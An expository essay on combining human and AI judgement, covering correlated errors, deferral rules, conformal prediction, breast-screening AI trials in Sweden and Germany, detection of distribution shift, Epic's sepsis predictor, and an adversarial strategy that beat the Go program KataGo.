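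Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, worked out how much such overlap costs. They had 145 people and five image-recognition programs classify distorted pictures, and recorded how confident each was. They then combined the answers in pairs using a statistical model. In the model, a classifier tends to give the right label a higher score than the wrong ones, but noise blurs the difference. Combining two equally good classifiers makes the difference stand out more clearly from the noise, by a factor of

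√(2 / (1 + ρ)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two classifiers' noise. If ρ is 0, a second opinion makes the signal 41% clearer. If ρ is 1, it adds nothing.

The correlation was around 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two programs, but only about 0.4 between a person and a program. By the formula, pairing a person with a program makes the signal about 20% clearer, while pairing two people or two programs makes it only about 8% clearer. So adding a somewhat less accurate program to a person can help more than adding a second person. This matters for breast screening, where a program might replace one of two human readers.

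Steyvers and colleagues compared mixed pairs with pairs of people and pairs of programs, not with one partner working alone, so their result doesn't establish synergy. They found that a mixed pair did better only when the person and the program were fairly close in accuracy. The more correlated the two are, the closer they must be. With zero correlation the gap could be wider, but one partner could still be too weak to be worth adding. AlexNet, one of the weaker programs, sometimes helped a person less than a second person did.

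People can also lose accuracy by not noticing that they and the machine are relying on the same evidence. Suppose a doctor starts from even odds that a patient has a disease, and a blood test raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. An AI system given the same result also estimates 80%. If the doctor treats this estimate as new evidence, the doctor will multiply the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, or 94%, even though both estimates rest on the same blood test.

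Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, build a mathematical model of this mistake, which they call correlation neglect. Let *v*(*H*) be the most that the human's information could reduce the expected loss if someone used it perfectly, and let *v*(*A*, *H*) be the same quantity for the human's and the AI's information together. The AI can then add at most

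*v*(*A*, *H*) − *v*(*H*).

An AI's advice makes a human's decisions worse if double counting and other misuse do more harm than the AI's evidence does good. The value this evidence adds may be very different from its value alone. If it merely repeats the human's evidence, it adds almost nothing, however accurate it is. But independent evidence can be worth more in combination than the sum of its separate values. When a disease is very rare, for example, neither the AI's evidence nor the doctor's might justify treatment alone, while the two together do.

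The model predicts different results for different amounts of overlap. With low overlap, even a weak AI helps. With moderate overlap, a weak AI does harm and a stronger one produces synergy. With high overlap, synergy never appears, and the best choice switches directly from the human alone to the AI alone as the AI improves. In all three cases, the AI alone eventually becomes the best choice if people get no better at using its advice. This result depends heavily on that assumption. Amin and colleagues conclude that learning to use AI well would postpone the point at which the human stops helping.

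### No rule for combining opinions is always safe

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no rule for combining the two opinions without human judgement, such as following whichever partner is more confident, comes with a useful guarantee. This holds even if both partners are perfectly calibrated, so that, for example, the answers each gives with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten.

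A made-up example shows what can go wrong. A radiologist and a program assess 100 lumps, and each gives every lump either a 60% or a 10% chance of being cancer:

| Radiologist | Program | Lumps | Cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 45 | 25 |
| 60% | 10% | 5 | 5 |
| 10% | 60% | 5 | 5 |
| 10% | 10% | 45 | 0 |

Suppose a radiologist and a machine assess the same 100 lumps, and each gives 50 of them a 60% chance of being cancer and the other 50 a 10% chance. Both are calibrated, so for each partner, 30 of the lumps rated at 60% are cancers, as are 5 of those rated at 10%. If each calls a lump cancer when its chance is above 50%, each is right about 75 lumps. They disagree about 10 lumps, all of which are cancers. If the pair follows whoever is more confident, it accepts the 10% rating for all 10, because 10% is further from 50% than 60% is. The pair is then right about only 70 lumps, fewer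 than either partner alone. Averaging the two probabilities gives the same result, because the average for those 10 lumps is 35%.

Classifying a lump as cancer whenever either partner's estimate was 60% would get 80 right. But the stated probabilities aren't enough to choose that rule, because one must also know that disagreements between these two partners usually mean cancer. The same rule could do badly with a different pair.

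The theorem covers every fixed rule that turns calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer. If a rule never does worse than the less accurate partner, it must essentially always follow the same partner, except that it may switch to the other when that partner is completely certain. Switching is safe in that case because a calibrated partner who gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1 is never wrong. Being 95% sure is not enough, because a partner who is right 95% of the time overall may be right much less often when the other disagrees.

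Peng and colleagues suggest an arrangement based on this exception, in which one partner decides and the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes. Meehl's example nearly meets their condition, since a newly broken leg makes it almost certain that someone won't go out. A vague feeling that the professor looks tired is much weaker evidence. Because people are never perfectly calibrated, even this arrangement gives no strict guarantee in practice.

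The theorem excludes a guarantee, but many rules still work well for particular pairs. Peng and his co-authors point to two conditions that make this possible. One is that the partners' predictions are independent, which nobody can generally ensure for a human and a machine. The other is a record of how the two have done on the same cases. Steyvers and his co-authors had such a record, and so did the chess "manager" that learned from its own pair's games. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the Steyvers model to large language models and again estimates the correlation between human and machine from past cases. Such a record is useful only while the partners and the cases stay similar, so a new scanner or a software update could make it misleading.

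### Is synergy the right thing to measure?

Besides being relative and retrospective, synergy as a measure ignores the size of the gain and the resources needed to achieve it, as Ferrario and colleagues point out. The colitis pair made about one more correct decision in every 60 than the clinicians did alone, but the clinicians had to consider every case twice. That extra work may be justified for a serious diagnosis but not for sorting holiday photographs, yet both gains would count equally as synergy. An overall gain can also hide a loss for some group of patients. And if we measure simple accuracy, as in the eight patterns, a missed bleed counts the same as a false alarm.

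They reply that synergy should be kept as evidence, not as the goal. They start from reliabilism, a theory of knowledge on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gives correct results. A patient deciding whether to accept a diagnosis therefore needs to know whether this doctor and this program, working together in this way, usually reach correct diagnoses. Past synergy counts in favour of the pair because it suggests that each has been correcting the other.

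On this view, synergy is not necessary for reliability. A doctor who always follows a perfect program is perfectly reliable, even though the two together are no more accurate than the program alone. Synergy is not sufficient either, because the pair may still be inaccurate, or may do well only until the next software update. Ferrario and his co-authors therefore ask whether a gain is large enough to matter, lasts, and places no heavy burden on the people involved. They call a gain that meets these conditions "efficient complementarity".

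The reply seems right, but accepting it means giving up much of synergy's appeal as a simple test of whether a combination works. On this account, how much past synergy matters relative to other evidence, such as staff training or checks on new kinds of patient, depends on the setting. Two hospitals could reasonably reach different decisions from the same results.

Whether the pair counts as more accurate also depends on what we compare it with. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) proposes a much stricter standard, under which the pair must beat whichever partner did better on each case. A pair that only chooses between its members' answers can never meet this standard, because it can at best tie. In the colitis study, at least one of the clinician and the machine was right 94.6% of the time, far more often than the pair, which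 was right 84.2% of the time. A pair estimating house prices can meet the standard, because the average of two estimates may be closer to the actual price than either estimate.

Ferrario suggests that this standard may suit high-stakes work. It is a good measure of how much accuracy a pair is missing, but a poor basis for deciding whether to keep the human. The alternative to a pair is one partner working alone, because nobody can assign each case in advance to the partner who will get it right.

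Whichever standard a hospital chooses, it will need to record the clinician's judgement before the machine's answer appears, then the machine's answer, the final decision and the eventual diagnosis. If it keeps only the final decisions, it can't tell which overrides were right.

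## Deciding who handles which case

In the colitis study, the clinician or the machine was often right about cases that the pair got wrong. A hospital could avoid those mistakes if it sent each patient to whichever partner would get the diagnosis right. Nobody can do this perfectly, but a record of who was right about past cases helps in guessing who will be right about the next one. In deferral, the machine uses this guess and passes the case to a human if the human is likely enough to do better.

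### The deferral rule

For a case *x*, let *e*<sub>M</sub>(*x*) be the machine's estimated chance of error and *e*<sub>H</sub>(*x*) the human's. Let *c* be the cost of the human's time, counted in errors. If a reading costs a fiftieth as much as a wrong answer, *c* is 0.02. The machine passes the case to the human when

*e*<sub>M</sub>(*x*) > *e*<sub>H</sub>(*x*) + *c*

and decides it otherwise. With *c* at 0.02 and invented error rates, five mammograms would go as follows:

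| Mammogram | Machine's chance of error | Human's chance of error | Human's, plus time | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 1% | 2% | 4% | Machine |
| Slightly unusual tissue | 5% | 4% | 6% | Machine |
| Lump of a kind radiologists know well | 8% | 1% | 3% | Human |
| Old scar, explained in the file | 15% | 2% | 4% | Human |
| Badly blurred image | 30% | 35% | 37% | Machine |

The human would do slightly better than the machine on the unusual tissue, but not by enough to justify a human reading. The machine also keeps the blurred image because, although it is quite likely to misread it, the human is even more likely to. A sensible clinic would take another picture, which is a third option with its own error rate and cost.

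The rule extends to more options. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), every expert has a fee, and the best choice for each case is the expert with the lowest expected loss plus fee. Using losses instead of error rates lets a missed cancer count for more than a false alarm.

The rule works well only if both of its estimates are accurate. A machine's estimate of its own error often fails on unfamiliar cases. The human's error rate was measured on the ordinary mix of cases, and it can change because the rule changes that mix. A radiologist who used to find one cancer in every 160 examinations may read differently when one in every 14 contains a cancer.

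### Training a machine to defer to a particular expert

A simpler machine would abstain whenever its chance of error exceeded some limit, regardless of who would take the case. With a limit of 10%, it would hand over the scar and the blurred image and keep the other three. The combined total of expected errors and time, measured in errors, is 0.55 for abstaining and 0.43 for deferral over the five mammograms. Abstaining does worse because the machine hands the blurred image to someone who will probably do worse on it, and keeps a lump that the radiologist would almost certainly have judged correctly.

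A machine can abstain without any information about the human, as the program in Leibig and colleagues' simulation did. To defer to a particular radiologist, it also has to learn where that radiologist makes mistakes. Campagner and colleagues credit Madras and co-authors with proposing and first analysing this kind of deferral in 2018.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave a practical way to train such a machine. It needs past cases with both the true answer and the expert's answer. The machine treats "pass" as one more possible answer, so a program that sorts lumps into benign and malignant has three outputs, whose scores add up to 1. On each past case, training reduces the quantity

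−log *p*<sub>true</sub> − *m* log *p*<sub>pass</sub>,

where *p*<sub>true</sub> is the score for the true answer, *p*<sub>pass</sub> is the score for passing, and *m* is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. Each case therefore pushes up the score for the true answer, and also the score for passing if the expert got it right.

Suppose that 70% of lumps with a certain appearance are benign, and that the expert is right about 80% of them. A perfectly trained machine gives scores in the ratio 70:30:80, or about 0.39 for benign, 0.17 for malignant and 0.44 for passing the case to the expert. Passing has the highest score, so the machine passes these lumps on. If the expert were right about only 60% of them, "benign" would have the highest score and the machine would classify them itself. This matches the deferral rule with no penalty for using the expert's time.

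A hospital would have to check the rule again when the expert retires or improves.

### Why the best split is hard to find

Finding the best split between human and machine would be trivial if both error rates were known for every case. In practice, the system has to learn a classifier and a rule for passing cases to the human at the same time, from limited data. The classifier should learn to handle the cases it will keep, but the right cases to keep depend on what it has learned.

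The number of errors also changes in jumps. A slight adjustment to the model usually changes no decisions, so training methods that rely on small improvements can't tell which adjustments would help. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) calls minimising the true loss directly "computationally intractable" for most families of models. Campagner and colleagues also cite work by De Toni and co-authors showing that achieving complementarity through deferral is computationally infeasible in general.

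Mozannar and Sontag's formula is a smooth substitute for the number of errors. Minimising it gives the best split if the model can represent any pattern. Real models can't, so minimising the substitute may miss a perfect split that the model could have represented. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) proposes another substitute that avoids this failure, and *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) looks for substitutes with both guarantees. These results apply when training reaches the minimum, but they don't ensure that it will.

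### Letting the machine draw up a short list

A machine can narrow the options and leave the choice to a human, instead of passing on the whole case. The short list is called a prediction set. One way to build it, conformal prediction, comes with a statistical guarantee.

Suppose a program assigns a probability to each of ten possible causes of a rash, and a clinic wants lists that contain the true cause at least 90% of the time. The clinic takes 99 past patients with known diagnoses who were not in the program's training data. It records the probability the program assigned to each patient's true cause and finds the tenth lowest of these 99 numbers. If that number is 8%, the list for a new patient contains every cause to which the program assigns a probability of at least 8%.

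The guarantee follows from counting. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, the probability for that patient's true cause is equally likely to take any rank among the 100. The list misses the true cause only if that probability is among the ten lowest, which happens at most 10% of the time. In general, for a chosen error rate *α*, a true answer *Y* and a list *C*(*X*),

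Pr(*Y* ∈ *C*(*X*)) ≥ 1 − *α*.

This guarantee holds even if the program is inaccurate or uncalibrated, though a poor program produces long lists. But it holds only on average across patients, so the lists could contain the true cause for nearly everyone with a common rash and miss it for half of those with a rare one. It also no longer holds when new patients differ from the earlier ones.

The list doesn't guarantee that the human will choose well. Suppose a doctor is right about 80% of rashes when working alone, and 95% when choosing from a list that contains the true cause. If the lists contain it 90% of the time, the doctor is right about 85.5% of rashes. A specialist who is right 92% of the time alone would do worse with the same lists, because nobody can exceed 90% by choosing from them. The clinic could ask for lists that contain the true cause 99% of the time, but they would be longer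 and less helpful. It could instead let the specialist choose a cause that isn't on the list, but this would again allow wrong overrides.

### When to automate and when to assist

Most systems now in use give advice on the whole question. Fügener, Walzner and Gupta, in *Roles of AI in Collaboration with Humans*, work out when that is better than leaving the task to the human or to the machine. Their answer depends on two habits of the person receiving the advice. Let *a* be the share of the person's own mistakes that correct advice puts right, and *b* the share of the person's own correct answers that wrong advice spoils. Let *θ* be the machine's odds of being right divided by the person's. Then advice makes the person more accurate when

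*θ* > *b* / *a*,

and the machine alone is more accurate than the advised person when

*θ* > (1 − *b*) / (1 − *a*).

Take a person who is right 70% of the time alone, with *a* at 0.6 and *b* at 0.3:

| Machine alone | Person with advice | Most accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 68.5% | Person alone (70%) |
| 80% | 80.2% | Person with advice |
| 90% | 84.1% | Machine alone |

Advice is the best option only while *θ* lies between the two limits, here 0.5 and 1.75. If *a* equals *b*, meaning that the person follows good and bad advice equally often, both limits are 1 and the range disappears. Someone who can't tell good advice from bad should therefore either work alone or leave the task to the machine. The formulas assume that the person's and the machine's mistakes on a given kind of task are independent, which is often untrue.

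Fügener and his co-authors then simulated a division by case, using an earlier experiment in which online workers sorted 100 pictures into ten classes. The AI had classified 77 of the pictures correctly. The researchers used the AI's confidence to assign each picture to the AI alone, people alone or people with advice, with enough human time in total for one person per picture. The AI alone classified the 64 pictures on which it was most confident. One person with advice classified each of another 16, and four or five people without advice classified each of the 20 hardest.

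Using the AI for every picture raised accuracy by 8.9 percentage points over having one unaided person judge each picture. Giving people advice on every picture raised it by 11.7 points, and dividing the pictures between the AI and people raised it by 19.5. Part of that last gain came from pooling several people's answers on the hard pictures, which a hospital with one specialist on duty could not do.

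The gain also depended on different pictures being hard for people and for the AI. The split gained 9.1 points, slightly less than using the AI for everything, in a subset where people's accuracy closely followed the AI's confidence, and 24.0 points in a subset where it did not.

Showing people the AI's confidence had almost no overall effect, because they followed less of its wrong advice but also less of its correct advice. The confidence score was useful for deciding who should handle each picture, but not for helping people judge the AI's advice.

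Automation also frees people's time for other work. When Fügener and colleagues gave that time a value, automation became the best choice for more tasks and assistance the best choice for considerably fewer. In one version of the model, where people and the AI mostly found the same tasks hard, an unaided human was never the best choice once the freed time was valued at ten points of accuracy.

### Does comparative advantage keep work for people?

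The value of someone's time depends on what else needs doing. Economists have used this to argue that people will have work even if machines become better at everything. The argument goes back to David Ricardo, who showed in 1817 that two countries can gain by trading even if one of them produces every good more efficiently.

Suppose each patient at a clinic needs one scan read and one letter written. In an hour, a machine can read 60 scans or write 30 letters, and a person can read 6 scans or write 6 letters, all equally well. The machine is better at both. In an eight-hour day they can deal with:

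| Arrangement | Patients a day |
|---|---|
| Machine alone | 160 |
| Person reads scans, machine does the rest | 176 |
| Person writes letters, machine does the rest | 192 |

The person should write the letters because writing a letter takes the machine as long as two scans but takes the person only as long as one. This is comparative advantage, and it applies only when machine time is scarce. If the machine had time to do both jobs for every patient, the person would add nothing.

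If the clinic buys a second copy of the machine, the copy adds 160 patients a day, while the person adds 32, a fifth as many. The clinic would therefore pay the person at most a fifth of what a machine costs to run. That is $200 a day if a machine costs $1,000 a day, but only $2 if it costs $10. The person still has a comparative advantage in writing letters, but $2 a day is not enough to live on, and organising the shared work would probably cost the clinic more than that.

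So the argument shows that people can do useful work while machines are scarce, but not that anyone will pay them a living wage for it. Copying software is cheap, but the computers that run it cost money, and a shortage of computing power could keep people's work valuable for some time.

In breast screening, by contrast, there are too few radiologists, but programs can read as many mammograms as a clinic wants.

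### The Swedish trial

Screening programmes have tried many ways to save radiologists' time. According to the review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026), the most common design in the studies replaces one of the two radiologists with AI and has another specialist settle disagreements. Other designs let the AI dismiss low-risk examinations, between 20% and 70% of the total, without a human reading them. Some of these also let the AI recall the most suspicious cases, and no radiologist can cancel the recall.

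The Swedish randomised trial, MASAI, was more cautious, because a radiologist read every examination (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*). A program gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 and above the program also marked suspicious spots, which they looked at after reading the unmarked images. They had instructions to recall the women in the top 1% of risk unless the alarm was obviously false. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

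An interim analysis showed how well the score sorted the first 40,000 or so examinations in the AI group:

| Risk score | Examinations | Radiologists | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

The program failed to score another 306, which had the ordinary reading.

Given these numbers, one reader is enough for most women. If the second reader contributes 13% of the cancers that two readers find, as in Leibig and colleagues' German data, a second reading of examinations scored 1 to 7 would find about one more cancer per 34,000 readings. For examinations scored 10, it would find about one per 106. These estimates are rough because the second reader's share may well differ between easy and difficult images.

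Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report the results of the full trial in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Radiologists in the AI group found 338 cancers, or 6.4 per 1,000 women, and those in the comparison group found 262, or 5.0 per 1,000. The AI group had 44% fewer readings (61,248 against 109,692) and no significant increase in false alarms.

The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which appear between one screening and the next. Finding more cancers at screening would not have been enough to show an improvement, because some of them might never have caused harm. In the final results, published in January 2026, Gommers and colleagues found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the comparison group, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of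 more than 20%, and it narrowly did. Lund University announced 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 against 93, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. The next screening would have found some of them at a later stage, so finding them earlier is a real benefit. Others may be harmless. Finding harmless cancers also raises the trial's measure of sensitivity, because the researchers divided the cancers found at screening by the total of those and the interval cancers. It is somewhat reassuring that 23 of the extra cancers were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and that about half of those 23 were high-grade.

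The trial tested the sorting of examinations together with the marks and scores, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the sorting and how much from the marks and scores. Lång and colleagues hoped that a high score would make radiologists more willing to recall a woman and a low score would make them less willing, but they warn that over-reliance could grow with time.

They also used one program, one make of mammography machine and one reading centre with mostly experienced radiologists. This matters because a program can fail on a particular make of machine, as the Swiss program did when it gave low scores to cancers on Philips images. In a Swedish-style scheme, cancers missed this way would get a reassuring score and therefore be read by only one radiologist.

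### Routine use in Germany

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites that used mammography machines from five makers. Two radiologists still read every examination. The AI program labelled 57% of examinations "normal". If a radiologist judged one of the 1.5% it found most suspicious to be unsuspicious, the program displayed an alert and showed where to look again.

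Radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each examination, and some preferred it for examinations already labelled "normal", so the women in the AI group were at lower risk. The raw detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without. After adjusting for the label and for which radiologists had read the images, the researchers estimated rates of 6.7 and 5.7, an increase of 17.6%, with a slightly lower recall rate. Most of the reported increase depends on this adjustment. The increase persisted in several checks and is similar to what the randomised Swedish trial found, but that trial is stronger evidence.

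The German study is more informative about what the AI and the radiologists each contributed. In the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their minds after 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They also found 20 cancers in examinations the AI had labelled "normal". Nobody yet knows how many of the alerts they rejected also marked cancers.

Those 20 cancers are roughly the ones the AI group would have missed if nobody had read the "normal" examinations. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that leaving such examinations unread would still find 16.7% more cancers than reading without AI, and would cut recalls by 15%. In the Spanish study that Allegretto reports, radiologists did not read the low-risk examinations. Detection rose by about the predicted amount, but recalls also rose. The programs and clinics differed, so this is not a direct test of the calculation.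 The recall results may differ because the German calculation keeps radiologists' decisions on the remaining examinations unchanged, while radiologists who know that the AI has already removed the low-risk examinations may recall more women.

Other countries are considering similar schemes. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 past examinations with three-dimensional mammography. If radiologists had read only the examinations that the program scored as high-risk, they would have had about 70% fewer to read and would have missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. England is starting a trial with nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (CNA, 2026).

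### Giving radiologists and AI separate roles

In both the Swedish and the German schemes, the program and the radiologist answer the same question about the same images. Rajpurkar and Topol would give the AI a different job, such as collecting the patient's history or drafting the report. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) also lists dividing roles as one of its principles for designing teams.

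Fügener and colleagues' formulas give a reason to try this. When the AI advises on the question the radiologist is answering, the benefit depends on how well the radiologist can tell good advice from bad. If the AI only finds the record of an old operation, the radiologist has new information to use, like the photographs in the house-price experiment, and doesn't have to judge a competing opinion.

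The disadvantage is that a mistake in one job carries over into the next. If the AI leaves the operation out of its summary, the radiologist may mistake the scar for a possible cancer and have no reason to open the full record. With two readings of the same image, a disagreement at least shows that one of them is wrong. A clinic that separates the roles would have to check samples of the AI's summaries against the full records, which also takes time.

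*How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (2026), a Norwegian study, found that replacing one of the two screening radiologists with AI would have only a low to moderate effect on the total workload at breast centres. Reading a screening examination takes 30 to 60 seconds, and the same radiologists examine women with symptoms and do other diagnostic work. An AI that prepared files or drafted reports for that work might save them more time than one that read every screening image, but it would need its own trials.

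## Recognising cases outside a machine's competence

The deferral rule depends on the machine's estimate of its own errors, which is often least reliable on unfamiliar cases, such as the Philips images in the Swiss screening programme.

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to build and test a system and the cases it receives in use. It may come from a new scanner, a new mix of patients, or a kind of object the system has no label for.

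### Why a program has an answer for everything

A program that sorts pictures into cats and dogs computes a score *z* for each label and turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*<sub>cat</sub> = e<sup>*z*<sub>cat</sub></sup> / (e<sup>*z*<sub>cat</sub></sup> + e<sup>*z*<sub>dog</sub></sup>).

The two probabilities add up to 1 whatever the picture shows. If a picture scores 5 for cat and 1 for dog, the program gives a 98% probability of a cat. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of −20 and −24 also give 98%. If very low scores on both labels meant that the picture resembled neither animal, the probabilities would not show it.

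A program trained to tell cats from dogs doesn't learn to recognise when a picture shows something else, because every training picture shows a cat or a dog. It learns whatever features separate the two. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an airplane. If pointed shapes usually mean a cat, the airplane's tail fin may lead the program to answer "cat" with high confidence, although nobody would confuse an airplane with a cat.

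A language model similarly always has a next word to produce, because it assigns probabilities to all possible next words. It can produce "I don't know", but only if its training made those words likely at that point. Asking a model how sure it is is of limited use. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that models put their confidence at 80% to 100% whether or not they were right. *SciPredict* (2026) asked models to predict the results of scientific experiments and found that their confidence did not separate the right predictions from the wrong ones.

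### What 90% means in a new place

A calibrated program's answers at 90% confidence are right nine times in ten, but only for the mix of cases on which someone checked it. Suppose a program assesses lumps at a referral clinic, where half the lumps are cancers, and a screening service then starts using it, where only a tenth are. In this invented example, the program rates 54% of cancers and 6% of harmless lumps as "90% likely to be cancer" in both places:

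| 1,000 lumps at | Cancers rated 90% | Harmless lumps rated 90% | Share that are cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral clinic (500 cancers) | 270 | 30 | 90% |
| Screening service (100 cancers) | 54 | 54 | 50% |

At the screening service, when the program gives a 90% chance of cancer, it is right only half the time. The lumps look just like those at the clinic, so inspecting the images would not reveal the problem. If the service knows how common cancer is among its own patients, it can easily correct the 90% to 50% by recalculating.

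A new scanner may change the image features on which the program's scores depend. Nobody can work out the effect by arithmetic alone, without images of confirmed cancers from that scanner. Even with such images, Blum and colleagues could only partly correct the Swiss program by lowering its threshold.

### Detecting unfamiliar cases

The simplest detector is a confidence threshold. The program passes a case to a human if its confidence in every label is below, say, 80%. Li and colleagues tested this method and several close variants on 14 image classifiers. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, the classifiers also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. Low confidence was also a poor sign of unfamiliarity, since the classifiers were often unsure about ordinary pictures that showed several objects.

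Only part of this criticism matters for deciding who should handle a case. A hospital would want a person to check an ambiguous image even if it was of a familiar kind, but wouldn't need one to check an unfamiliar image that the program classifies correctly. The dangerous cases are those where the program is confident and wrong, because a confidence threshold doesn't send them to a person.

Another method measures distance from the training data. The program turns each picture into a long list of numbers, called features, and the detector checks how far a new picture's features lie from those of the training pictures. This would catch an input with strange features, but a program learns only the features that help with its own task. Li and colleagues trained one on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. It had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, so the features of the two overlapped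 heavily. The distance score ranked a random dog as stranger than a random familiar picture only 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

Even when the useful features are present, the detector has to find them among many irrelevant ones. Keeping only the most useful features improved detection by more than ten percentage points on average. However, the researchers needed examples of the unfamiliar pictures to choose those features, and features chosen for one kind of unfamiliar picture made other kinds harder to detect.

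A third approach is to train several models and look for disagreement. Models that start from different random settings may give different answers when the training data don't determine the answer. But adding more data of the familiar kind makes the models agree more, even on inputs unlike anything in the data. In Li and colleagues' experiment, which used a mathematical approximation to a large set of models, detection of such inputs got worse as the training data grew.

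Developers can also add an "anything else" label and train the program on examples of it. Li and colleagues did this with a program that distinguished keyboards from porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "anything else". The program then rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but often failed to reject hamsters and mice. Detection of unfamiliar pictures improves slowly as models get larger. Even with the largest model Li and colleagues tested, some unfamiliar pictures had features that no detector could separate from those of familiar pictures.

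Li and colleagues conclude that this whole approach to detecting unfamiliar inputs is mistaken. Their experiments seem to me to support a weaker claim, that the detectors catch only some kinds of unfamiliar input. That is still a problem for a hospital, because nobody knows beforehand which kinds will turn up.

A much simpler check works for some shifts. An image file normally records which machine produced it, so a clinic can send every image from an untested machine to a radiologist. The clinic then needs a correct list of tested machines, which a licence may not supply. The Swiss program's licence, for example, covered the Philips machine.

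### Watching the results

A clinic can also wait for the true answers and count the program's mistakes. This catches errors that detectors missed, but only after they have affected patients, and it can take a long time. At about six cancers per 1,000 screening examinations, a clinic would need nearly 6,000 examinations on a new scanner to collect 35 cancers, the number used in the Swiss finding about Philips images. Some missed cancers would be discovered only a year or two later.

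Changes in the program's output show up sooner. The London sites took about two weeks to see that Google's system was flagging too many women. It is less obvious when a program misses cancers, and a fall in its scores might only mean that the patients are healthier.

Researchers have therefore tried to estimate a program's accuracy on new cases without knowing the right answers. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares ten such methods, using 1,444 trained models and 29 sets of shifted test data. The methods worked for some kinds of shift, such as artificially corrupted pictures, but not for the full range of complex real-world shifts.

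### The sepsis predictor

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American maker of medical-records software, released a model that alerted hospitals to patients likely to develop sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

The usual measure of a sepsis prediction model is the chance that it scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of Epic's model gave results from 0.47 to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's prediction tools did worse in outside tests than in Epic's own, and that their performance varied widely between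 hospitals.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest several causes, including the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the model could score well on past records by flagging patients whose doctors already suspected one, which is no use as a warning.

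Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. To compare them, they set each system's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Model's score (0.5 is guessing) | Threshold needed | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
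|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, and about as well as Epic had reported from its own tests (0.83 to 0.86). But the thresholds still varied a lot between sites. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and the software would not have shown this. The model did worst at the two sites that consisted only of large specialist centres, where patients tend to have more complicated illnesses.

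The study also illustrates a difficulty with monitoring. An alert may prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and laboratory cultures, and the researchers used those same orders to decide who had sepsis, so a false alarm could end up being counted as correct. They were somewhat reassured that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the new version arrived. Running both versions without showing doctors the alerts would have been a cleaner test, but the hospitals depended on the alerts. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model.

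### Go programs with a blind spot

In Go, players take turns placing stones and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. The best programs have been far stronger than any person for years. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes training an opponent to look for weaknesses in one of them, KataGo. The opponent found a strange strategy in which it lets KataGo surround a small group of its stones, then surrounds KataGo's ring of stones from outside. KataGo does not react until it is too late to save the ring.

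The strategy won 97% of games against the version of KataGo current at the time. People could also learn it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, used it to win 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a popular server.

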